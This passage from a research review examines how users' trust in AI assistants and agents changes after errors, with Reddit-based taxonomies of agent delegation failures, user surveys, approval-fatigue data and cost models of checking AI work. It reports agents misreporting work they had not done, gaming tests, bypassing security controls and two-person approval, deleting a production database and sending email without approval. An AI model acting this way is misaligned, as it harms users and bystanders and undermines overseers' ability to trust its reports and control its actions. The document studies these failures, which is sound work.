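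This seems very different from people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, but the studies were designed differently. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people 10 or 15 imperfect forecasts before they made a single choice. In the student studies, that choice covered ten forecasts. Biswas and colleagues' participants decided again in every round, so they could reduce their reliance gradually. One bad summary probably won't make the manager stop using her agent, but a run of them might, especially if she has to decide once for the whole year.

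Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, her starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the participant's belief. An agent that keeps missing word limits may therefore lose some of a user's trust on spreadsheets too, though most of the loss should be confined to writing tasks. Biswas and colleagues call the carry-over irrational because the tasks are unrelated, but with a real assistant it may be partly sensible, since the same model does all the work and poor performance in one area can be a clue to its performance in others.

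The study has limits. Each task always had the same accuracy, so the effect of poor accuracy can't be fully separated from the effect of the grammar task. People also saw the correct answer every time, but the manager will see it only if she checks.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a stronger link between trust and reliance. Across its tasks, trust correlated at 0.50 to 0.78 with wrongly accepting advice and at −0.74 to −0.90 with wrongly rejecting it. These correlations use averages for each level of trust, which smooth out differences among people, so trust would predict an individual's behaviour less well. Recent events may matter more than a settled attitude. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) interprets earlier findings as a sign that reliance depends on how noticeable the latest errors were, along with other cues in the situation.

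### Do easy failures cost more trust?

In a think-aloud study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant rejected ChatGPT's answer after it contradicted itself, explaining that it "doesn't answer these simple questions consistently, I don't trust it as much." This was one person talking about factual answers, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a missed word limit.

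Bayes' rule also predicts this effect if people expect the assistant to succeed at easy things. By the same formula, a failure lowers the manager's trust by about 9 points if she expected success 95 per cent of the time, and by under 5 points if she expected it half the time. The drop depends more on how surprising the mistake is than on how serious it is. Once she learns that language models often miscount words, another miscount should hardly affect her opinion.

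Users may not know at first that what is easy for people differs from what is easy for a model. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word far more reliably than they hit an exact word count, which anyone can check in a word processor. Users who judge a model by human standards would take a miscount as a sign of carelessness and might start to doubt the model's figures as well. That inference is weak, because counting words has little to do with getting figures right.

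In the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, users were slightly more dissatisfied with false or inconsistent answers (6.5) than with bad length, structure or tone (6.1), but the paper reports no statistically detectable difference. These ratings measure dissatisfaction rather than trust, and a user can be very annoyed that a summary is too long and still believe every figure in it.

### What restores trust

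Later successes restore trust, but slowly. Under Bayes' rule, a user who expected the assistant to succeed 80 per cent of the time needs four successes to make up for one failure. A user who expected 95 per cent needs 19, which takes nearly five years for a quarterly board summary. On average, participants changed their trust by half as much as Bayes' rule implies at each step. This makes both the fall and the recovery smaller but doesn't change the number of successes needed. Real users may regain trust sooner, or never, and the manager could speed up the recovery by giving the agent practice summaries.

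Correcting an error can restore some of the lost trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), general trust averaged 84.6 when a human advisor made no errors and 63.9 when the advisor did. When an AI assistant corrected the error, the average was 72.6 in one version and 67.3 in another. At best, correction restored about two fifths of the lost trust. In this study an AI corrected a person, so the results are only a rough guide to how trust changes when an assistant corrects its own summary.

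Shao and colleagues found that 77 per cent of conversations in which users corrected a factual error ended productively, compared with 62 per cent for repairs in general. In the productive conversations, the work got back on track, but users may still have checked the next answer more carefully.

Explanations are riskier. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving the decisions they made together, and others in which citations raised trust even though they did little to support the answer. If an agent explains convincingly why it used the year-to-date total, the manager may trust it more when she should be checking the figure.

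Whether an apology helps probably depends on what went wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that, in research on people, repairing trust depends on both the type of violation and the response to it. The same research separates a partner's perceived ability from its perceived integrity. A missed word limit looks like a lack of ability, and the user can see at once whether the next draft is better. An apology adds little to that evidence, because a model can apologise fluently and then exceed the limit again.

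Letting people change the output may do more than either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey again had people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, in three studies with money at stake. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A chat assistant allows this by default, since the manager can cut the last 40 words herself. With an agent, she can make changes only if she sees the draft before the agent acts on it.

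## Which agent failures make users less willing to delegate

Most of the experiments on trust asked people to judge answers or forecasts. An agent's user also has to judge how it did the work. Suppose the finance manager's agent writes an excellent summary but emails it to the board without her approval. She may never give it access to her email again. If it instead spent two hours on a job that should take two minutes, she would be annoyed but might well use it again the next day.

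### What people report

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and models. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. This can happen even when the task succeeds. The definition excludes cases where an agent just isn't capable enough, such as when it can't fix a bug.

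The researchers sorted 120 failure reports into categories by hand, then had a language model search larger samples for failures that did not fit any of them. This produced 23 categories. GPT-5.1 then labelled every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
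| Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Fourteen other categories | 23.2% |

The 13.0 per cent figure probably understates how many complaints involve a broken instruction, because agents also break explicit instructions in other categories. The researchers composed scenarios from real posts. In one about work outside the task, the user had told the agent to stay in a single folder. In one about security controls, the user had said that a directory was read-only, and the agent gave itself permission to change a file there. Adding these two categories, and a small one for agents that exceed their assigned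 role, would raise the share to 22.6 per cent. That is probably too high, because many reports in the added categories won't involve an explicit instruction. The 13.0 per cent also mainly covers instructions about how to work, such as "ask before editing", so a summary that exceeds its word limit might not count.

Complaints on Reddit are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues later asked 73 users which failures they had experienced, and the resulting ranking barely correlated with the Reddit ranking (0.03). Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, but this behaviour made up only 1.3 per cent of the failures reported on Reddit.

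GPT-5.1 also missed a third of the failures in a check against human labels on 95 posts, though about 95 per cent of its labels were right. It probably found a smaller share of the failures in the full collection, since most of the 95 posts were ones it had already flagged.

### A falling share of complaints

Four of the categories concern adherence: ignoring instructions, departing from the plan, planning something the user didn't ask for, and following an outdated plan. Together they fell from 31.4 per cent of reported failures in January 2025 to 20.7 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period, a growing share of complaints concerned agents that wasted time or money or failed to stop when they should have.

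Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which offer more opportunities for waste. This is plausible, and newer coding agents do comply with more of their rules in tests. But a falling share doesn't show that agents ignored fewer instructions. Suppose that a month begins with 31 complaints about adherence and 69 about everything else. Three very different later months would all produce the reported fall:

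| Invented month | Adherence complaints | Other complaints | Adherence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 31 | 69 | 31% |
| Adherence improves, the rest stays the same | 18 | 69 | 21% |
| Adherence stays the same, the rest gets worse | 31 | 119 | 21% |
| Both get worse | 62 | 238 | 21% |

In the last case, twice as many people complain about adherence as before. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many tasks users delegated and how many instructions they gave, and they can't learn either from Reddit posts. Delegation was growing. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to the company's coding agent rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent that August.

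The adherence share could also fall because the mix of people posting changed. Complaints about agents that run on without progress were most common in communities for people who run models on their own computers. If those communities grew faster than the others, the share would fall even with no change in how agents behaved. Users may also stop posting about a failure once they come to expect it.

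### How much each failure deters

The survey covered 73 users in July and August 2026. All of them used agents often, and 45 per cent were software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 failures. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Each failure received 14 to 17 sets of ratings.

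Participants were clearly less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control than after other failures. Their willingness averaged 2.14, close to "slightly unlikely", compared with about 3.0, or "neither likely nor unlikely", for the other failures. They also rated bypassing a security control the most serious failure, at 4.24, just ahead of exposing private information at 4.14. They considered it much less serious when agents were wrong about which tools they had (1.83) or asked for permission unnecessarily (1.93).

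*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to the live system, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent. Bypassing a control like this worries people because the control exists to catch other mistakes, so a user has to wonder what else the agent might do.

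Mittal and colleagues do not single out ignored instructions or departures from the plan as especially serious or off-putting when they discuss the ratings. This suggests that both were closer to the average of 3.0 than to 2.14. But with about 16 ratings per failure, the survey could detect only large differences. The evidence for even the 0.9-point gap for security controls was not overwhelming (p = 0.019), so the survey would probably have missed a gap of half a point.

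The averages for these two failures also combine minor and serious events. In one scenario about ignored instructions, the agent rewrote much of a small personal project, and the user had to undo half the changes. In one about departures from the plan, the agent deleted a company's entire production database. How much a broken instruction deters users from delegating probably depends more on what the instruction was protecting than on the fact that the agent broke it.

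The low score for security controls may partly reflect who rated it. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, compared with about half of raters for the other failures. People who only imagined a failure were generally about 0.9 points less willing to delegate again than people who had experienced one. That difference would lower the security score by about 0.2 points, leaving a gap of about 0.7.

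Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassed security controls, consequential steps taken without asking, and false reports of completed work as both serious and hard to notice. Some agents may therefore keep users' confidence only because users don't notice their worst failures. The survey also undercounts such failures, since people can report only what they noticed.

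### Does living through a failure make it less off-putting?

Participants who had experienced a failure found it less serious than those who had not, and were more willing to delegate again. The table gives the differences after Mittal and colleagues allowed for variation between participants and between failures. Of the 365 sets of ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who thought it could happen to them, and 64 from people who thought it would not.

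| Compared with people who had experienced the failure | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought it could happen to them | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| People who thought it would not happen | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

The difference in willingness is large, at almost a full point on a five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues compare it to a known pattern in which people give a risk more weight when they have read about it than when they have learned of it from experience. On this view, users who have lived through a failure know that they can recover from it and know some remedies. For example, a manager who has corrected a wrong figure knows that the repair takes five minutes, while one who has only read about such an error may picture the figure reaching the board.

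However, the two groups judged different events. People with experience described and rated their own most recent incident, while the others read a scenario and rated a failure they had to imagine. An experienced user might have rated a skipped test as a minor departure from the plan, while someone without such experience might have just read about the deleted database. Mild incidents are presumably more common than disasters, so this difference alone could make experienced users seem calmer. It could also explain why they found failures easier to notice, because they couldn't recall failures they had missed.

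The survey also left out people who had stopped using agents. The researchers recruited frequent users because they wanted people who could recognise and describe these failures, and participants averaged 4.59 out of 5 for how often they delegated. Suppose 100 people experience the same failure. Thirty rate their willingness to delegate again at 1.5 and stop using agents, while seventy rate it at 4 and continue. The average for all 100 is 3.25, but a later survey of current users would find 4. Leaving out the people who quit would raise the average by 0.75 points, even if nobody had learned anything.

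Allowing for differences between participants helps if some people are more forgiving of every failure, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone who has had only minor failures may still be using agents, while an equally forgiving person who lost a database may have stopped. Current users have therefore mostly experienced failures that didn't drive them away.

Other studies confirm that some people trust or use AI less after it makes errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that experience with invented answers had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent reported a minor loss of trust and 31 per cent a significant one. One participant had gone back to ordinary web searches. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw an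 AI tool make more errors used it less. Both studies concern errors in output, but they make it unlikely that failures generally make people more willing to delegate. A more cautious reading of the survey is that people who keep using agents have mostly found the failures manageable. To learn more, researchers would have to follow users from before their first bad failure, including those who later quit.

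### What users change afterwards

Mittal and colleagues asked every participant what they did, or would do, after the failure. Among people who had experienced it, rewriting the instructions was the most common long-term change, making up 36 per cent of the changes they described. Others restricted what the agent could do without asking, or checked more of its work themselves. People tended to restrict permissions after an agent had overstepped its authority, and to check by hand after it had misreported its work or used a trick to pass a test.

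One participant's agent changed more code than it should have. The participant discarded all of its changes and redid the intended fix alone. After that, they stated the limits of each task explicitly and read every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet they rated the failure "slightly serious" and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. Users can therefore remain willing to delegate even after a failure that causes them a good deal of extra work.

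Rewriting the instructions makes sense if the request was vague, but it helps less when the agent ignored a clear instruction. In the scenario about the personal project, the user had told the agent to change only two places and made it repeat the rules before it started. Tests on coding agents show that different wording can help, but each added rule is one more that the agent has to follow. The survey doesn't show how well any of these changes worked.

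People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while experienced users tended to suggest instructions and checking. This is a little surprising, because restrictions work even when an agent ignores its instructions. Experienced users may avoid restrictions because they also block useful work. They may also be unable to set the restrictions they want because, according to Pochampally and colleagues, current agents don't let users set a separate permission level for each action.

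Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents show users a trial run before risky tasks, organise progress reports around the user's goals, and provide screenshots or short recordings as evidence of what they did. They didn't test these ideas, and other researchers have given users little help with such problems. The team had an AI agent search for influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar signs of an active research field, and it found 214 across the 23 failures. Only 20 concerned agents working for a user whose expectations mattered. Research also tended to be less developed for the failures that more participants had experienced (correlation −0.46). The search surely missed some work, but the scarcity fits the tests of instruction following, which rarely involve a real user.

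### Regret when the agent did what it was told

Users can also object to an action that breaks no instruction. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five everyday tasks. The students had all used ChatGPT but had little experience with agents. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

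| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least by far on the email task, where they also most wanted to approve its actions. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most nevertheless thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her explicit approval.

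The agent broke no instruction, because the task was to write *and send* the email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Better instruction following would not have prevented this regret, since an agent that took the request literally would always send the email without review. The finance manager avoids the problem only because she thought to ask for a draft.

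Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that a user who can't formally specify the outcome has given the agent a licence instead of a task. The students evidently didn't see it that way, since they had let the agent choose the words but still expected to approve them before the professor saw them.

High stakes alone don't explain the reaction. Pochampally and colleagues designed the file check to be the highest-stakes task, because submitting the wrong version could cost a student marks. But the students trusted the agent about as much there as on the schedule, and were the least concerned about approval. The agent only named a file, which they could check before submitting it, whereas the email had already reached someone else and couldn't be recalled.

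A harmless action can still cause some regret if it surprises the user. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file, though the schedule was useful.

Students' trust recovered after the email and was at its highest, 3.95, in the next task, the comparison of internship offers. A bad experience with the assistant on one kind of action evidently didn't lower their trust in it for others, at least within a 45-minute session. This fits Lee and See's idea that people can trust a system for some functions and not others.

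With 20 participants, the study can detect a difference as large as the one between 4.65 and 2.85, and the demand for approval was significantly higher for the email than for every other task. But it can't establish how common the reaction is among users in general. Even if all 20 students object, the true share among similar students could be as low as about 83 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), and computer science students at one university aren't typical users. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 5 out of 17 people had seen an agent bypass a security control, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 56 per cent.

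The study also can't show which feature of the email task mattered. Sending an email is irreversible, involves another person and reflects on the sender, and the students did all five tasks in the same order. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have come from disappointing text. Disappointing text would be a weaker explanation for the demand for approval, since all 20 students specifically objected to the missing confirmation. The students knew the email went only to a test account, which probably made their reactions milder than they would be in real life.

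A similar study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), observed 31 people using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The agents generally completed the tasks, but a recurring problem was that they "presume trust without establishing credibility".

Whether a user regrets an agent's action depends partly on the agent's set-up. Wang and colleagues used two public databases to gather 695 incidents in which an AI agent had failed people who used or encountered it. They compared cases where the user took part in every step with cases where the agent worked largely by itself. All 12 of their failure types occurred in both groups, but in different forms. When the agent worked largely by itself, some failures harmed people who had never used it, and some could not be undone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the set-up as well as on the model. OpenClaw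 would have caused much less regret with the same model and email if it had shown the user the text first.

The databases contain only incidents that attracted public attention, so they can't show how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues also missed some relevant incidents. When they checked a tenth of the records their search had passed over, 8.2 per cent qualified, which suggests about 230 more incidents remained in the databases. All the incidents they found in the check fit their existing types of failure.

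After the session, 18 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 considered it more capable. None refused to use it again. Nine would use it only for low-stakes personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Regret seems to have made most of them more selective about what they would delegate.

### Unreliability as a general worry

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is much larger than these studies but describes failures in less detail. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude.ai users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. It asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and Claude then sorted the answers into categories. The most common concern was "Unreliability", at 26.7 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent and human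 autonomy at 21.9 per cent.

The unreliability category mainly covers false content and the work of checking it. The examples in its definition are "hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations, verification burden defeating the purpose". Anthropic summarises it as a worry that "AI won't do what it's supposed to", which could include ignored instructions. The interviews asked about AI in general, not agents. The autonomy category includes AI making decisions without oversight, so some of that worry may be closer to the students' regret.

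The most common concern is not necessarily the strongest, since people who named any of the 13 main concerns often named more than one. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than worry about unreliability did.

In a separate analysis of how AI affects decisions, 37 per cent of people described unreliability as a harm, and 79 per cent of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it, but lawyers were also the group most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions. This is consistent with people continuing to use AI despite its failures because they still find it worthwhile. But everyone interviewed was an active Claude user, so these interviews also leave out people who didn't find it worthwhile.

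## What checking costs, and when delegating pays

A rough calculation can show when an agent saves more work than its mistakes create. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose the finance manager can either write the board summary herself or hand it to the agent and check the result. On average, delegating takes less time if

$$c + (1-p)\,[\,d\,r + (1-d)\,L\,] < D$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
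|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Time to do the task herself | 60 minutes |
| $c$ | Time to write the request and check the result | 10 minutes |
| $r$ | Time to repair a failure she catches | 20 minutes |
| $L$ | Loss from a failure she misses | 300 minutes |
| $p$ | Chance that the agent meets every constraint | Varies |
| $d$ | Chance that she catches a failure | Varies |

If the agent meets every constraint half the time and she catches 90 per cent of its failures, delegating costs $10 + 0.5 \times (0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 300) = 34$ minutes. The other cases work the same way:

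| | She catches 90% of failures | She catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent meets every constraint 50% of the time | 34 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Agent meets every constraint 95% of the time | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |

Her chance of noticing a failure matters about as much as the agent's compliance. Starting from the worst case, a much better agent would save her 122 minutes per summary, and much better checking would save 112. If she catches 90 per cent of failures, delegating is slightly better than writing the summary herself even when the agent always fails (58 minutes), because repairing a draft is much quicker than writing one.

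In ComplexIF, models met every constraint in about 72 per cent of tasks with four to six constraints. At that rate, the manager would have to catch at least 43 per cent of the failures for delegating to be worthwhile.

The calculation treats all failures alike, but some constraints are much easier to check than others. Here is a version with separate (and again invented) numbers for three of hers:

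| Failure | How often | Chance she catches it | Repair | Loss if missed | Average cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 300 words | 10% | 100% | 5 min | – | 0.5 min |
| A year-to-date figure | 5% | 30% | 20 min | 300 min | 10.8 min |
| Sent without approval | 1% | 0% | – | 600 min | 6.0 min |

She would see the agent break the word limit most often, but that does her the least harm, so she should spend her checking time on the figures. Checking the finished summary doesn't help with the third failure, so it would be better to remove the agent's permission to send.

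Users in the survey by Mittal and colleagues expected the worst failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, averages can understate the cost of failures. Suppose half of all failures are minor (a loss of 20 minutes, caught 90 per cent of the time) and half are serious (a loss of 580 minutes, caught 10 per cent of the time). Using the average loss of 300 minutes and the average catch rate of 50 per cent gives a cost of 160 minutes per failure, but the true cost is 272 minutes.

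However, the calculation ignores the manager's own mistakes. If she would put a wrong figure in one summary out of 20 and miss it, doing the task herself effectively takes 75 minutes once those errors are counted.

### How well people check

Claude Code can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since careful users would also approve most prompts if most commands were harmless.

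Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

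The company was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted outside confirmation of other claims in the post.

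Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Plans come up less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about, so they are probably easier to judge than a single technical command. But a rejection can also mean that the user has had a better idea, and people don't necessarily reject the right plans. Most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted the flawed plans.

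This is a reason for the manager to want few approval requests. If an agent asks before opening every file, she will be in the habit of clicking "approve" without checking by the time it asks to send the summary to the board.

Checking finished work is a different task, and people seem to do it better, though not well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In the manager's calculation, with that catch rate and an agent that succeeds 72 per cent of the time, delegating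 would take 63 minutes, compared with 60 for doing the work herself.

Participants went beyond running the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 their extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but of those, they overlooked what it meant in five and failed to fix the problem in four.

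After 34 of the 43 misses, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than others, but skilled programmers did. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects, while the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. The manager should therefore be better at catching a wrong quarter in a financial report than a fault in a spreadsheet macro that she couldn't have written.

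A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may not replicate. Learning how they had done may have had a more lasting effect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although some of the rise could be due to practice.

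How an agent presents its work also affects checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the child's price because it couldn't find it, and only three people noticed.

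The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. These are the results for wrong answers:

| Summary | Errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist resembles checking a response one constraint at a time, which also made LLM judges more accurate. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences, and participants were thinking aloud, which takes time. Still, their comments suggest that the flowchart did worst because the agent's reasonable-looking process often led them to accept a wrong answer.

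In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right.

### How long checking takes

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare each AI result with one by a professional. On 220 of the tasks, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and reviewing an AI result took 109 minutes. The reviewers were seeing each task for the first time, so someone who had set the task herself would probably review the result faster.

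They then estimated how long the work would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and redid the whole task whenever the model's work wasn't better than the professional's. This is the manager's calculation, assuming that the expert catches every failure ($d = 1$) and that each repair takes as long as the task itself ($r = D$). On these assumptions, a model saves time only if it wins more than 109/404, or 27 per cent, of the comparisons. GPT-5 won 39.0 per cent, which would make the expert 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent, so the expert would finish sooner without it.

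The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a result can lose the comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". But the estimate also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, which makes it too optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The experts rated about 3 per cent of the losing results as catastrophic.

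Newer models would surely win more often, but someone would still have to read their output. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same figures that an expert who reviewed everything would work at most 3.6 times as fast, even with a version of GPT-5 that never failed.

People can review less of an AI system's work if they know which results to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of about ten reviews per hundred tasks that accuracy alone would not show. The second system may have given better clues about which results were doubtful.

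Measuring checking in minutes also misses some of the effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased people's measured workload, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still had to understand the code and now also had to compare it with what the AI told them. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described reading results "line by line" because they were accountable for them. However, developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said that routine coding took less work than before. Verifying became a larger share of their work and creating a smaller one, but they didn't report reviewing more code.

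### How much checking is worth doing

So far the manager's checking time has been fixed, but she can choose to look for longer. Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of finding a failure that is still there. If finding one takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. In the symbols used above, the total cost is lowest at

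$$V^* = \kappa \ln \frac{(1-p)(L-r)}{\kappa}$$

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose it takes the manager 5 minutes on average to find a failure. Her other numbers then give:

| Agent meets every constraint | Best checking time | Failures she catches | Summaries that go out with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 17 minutes | 96% | 1.8% |
| 72% | 14 minutes | 94% | 1.8% |
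| 95% | 5 minutes | 64% | 1.8% |
| 99% | None | None | 1.0% |

As the last column shows, a better agent saves her time, but surprisingly the board sees just as many faulty summaries, because she sensibly checks less. Quality improves only when the agent fails in fewer than 1.8 per cent of summaries, and at that point she should not check at all. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent is that good, she would first need to check 167 summaries in a row thoroughly and find no failures, which would take nearly 42 years at four summaries a year.

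Trusting the agent too much saves time at first but loses more later. Suppose it fails half the time but she believes it fails one time in 20. She checks for 5 minutes instead of 17 and makes fewer repairs, which saves about 15 minutes per summary. The failures she misses then add 48 minutes on average. Lijo cites an experiment with a similar result. On a task just beyond what the model could do well, consultants who used it finished sooner than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

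The model's assumption that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the failure is doubtful, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed one of the hidden defects only 8 per cent of the time. The reviewers in Lijo's own experiment were AIs rather than people, and they tended to check either nearly everything or almost nothing.

The person who checks may not be the one who bears the loss from a missed failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker and an employer who value success differently. Suppose the company loses 300 minutes to a wrong figure but the manager loses only 30. By the formula above, the best checking time for her is then zero even if the agent fails half the time, so she may let bad summaries through without being lazy or overconfident.

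Their model also predicts that small differences in checking ability can lead to opposite choices. With the first set of numbers and an agent that succeeds half the time, a manager who catches 70 per cent of failures should write the summary herself (delegating would come to 62 minutes), while one who catches 73 per cent should delegate (58 minutes). Neither manager would lose much by choosing wrongly, but an employer who bears a larger loss might.

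### Which tasks people hand over

People don't make these calculations, and surveys suggest that their choices only partly match them. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 ratings of 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to diagnosing cancer. Each participant rated one task and chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, or full automation. The most common choice was a person leading with AI help. About five people rated each task, and no task's average rating favoured full automation.

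Half of the participants imagined doing the task themselves and half imagined asking someone else to do it. These are some of the correlations with how much they would delegate:

| Rating of the task | Doing it themselves | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that it shares their interests and values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Need for social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
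| Need for creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |

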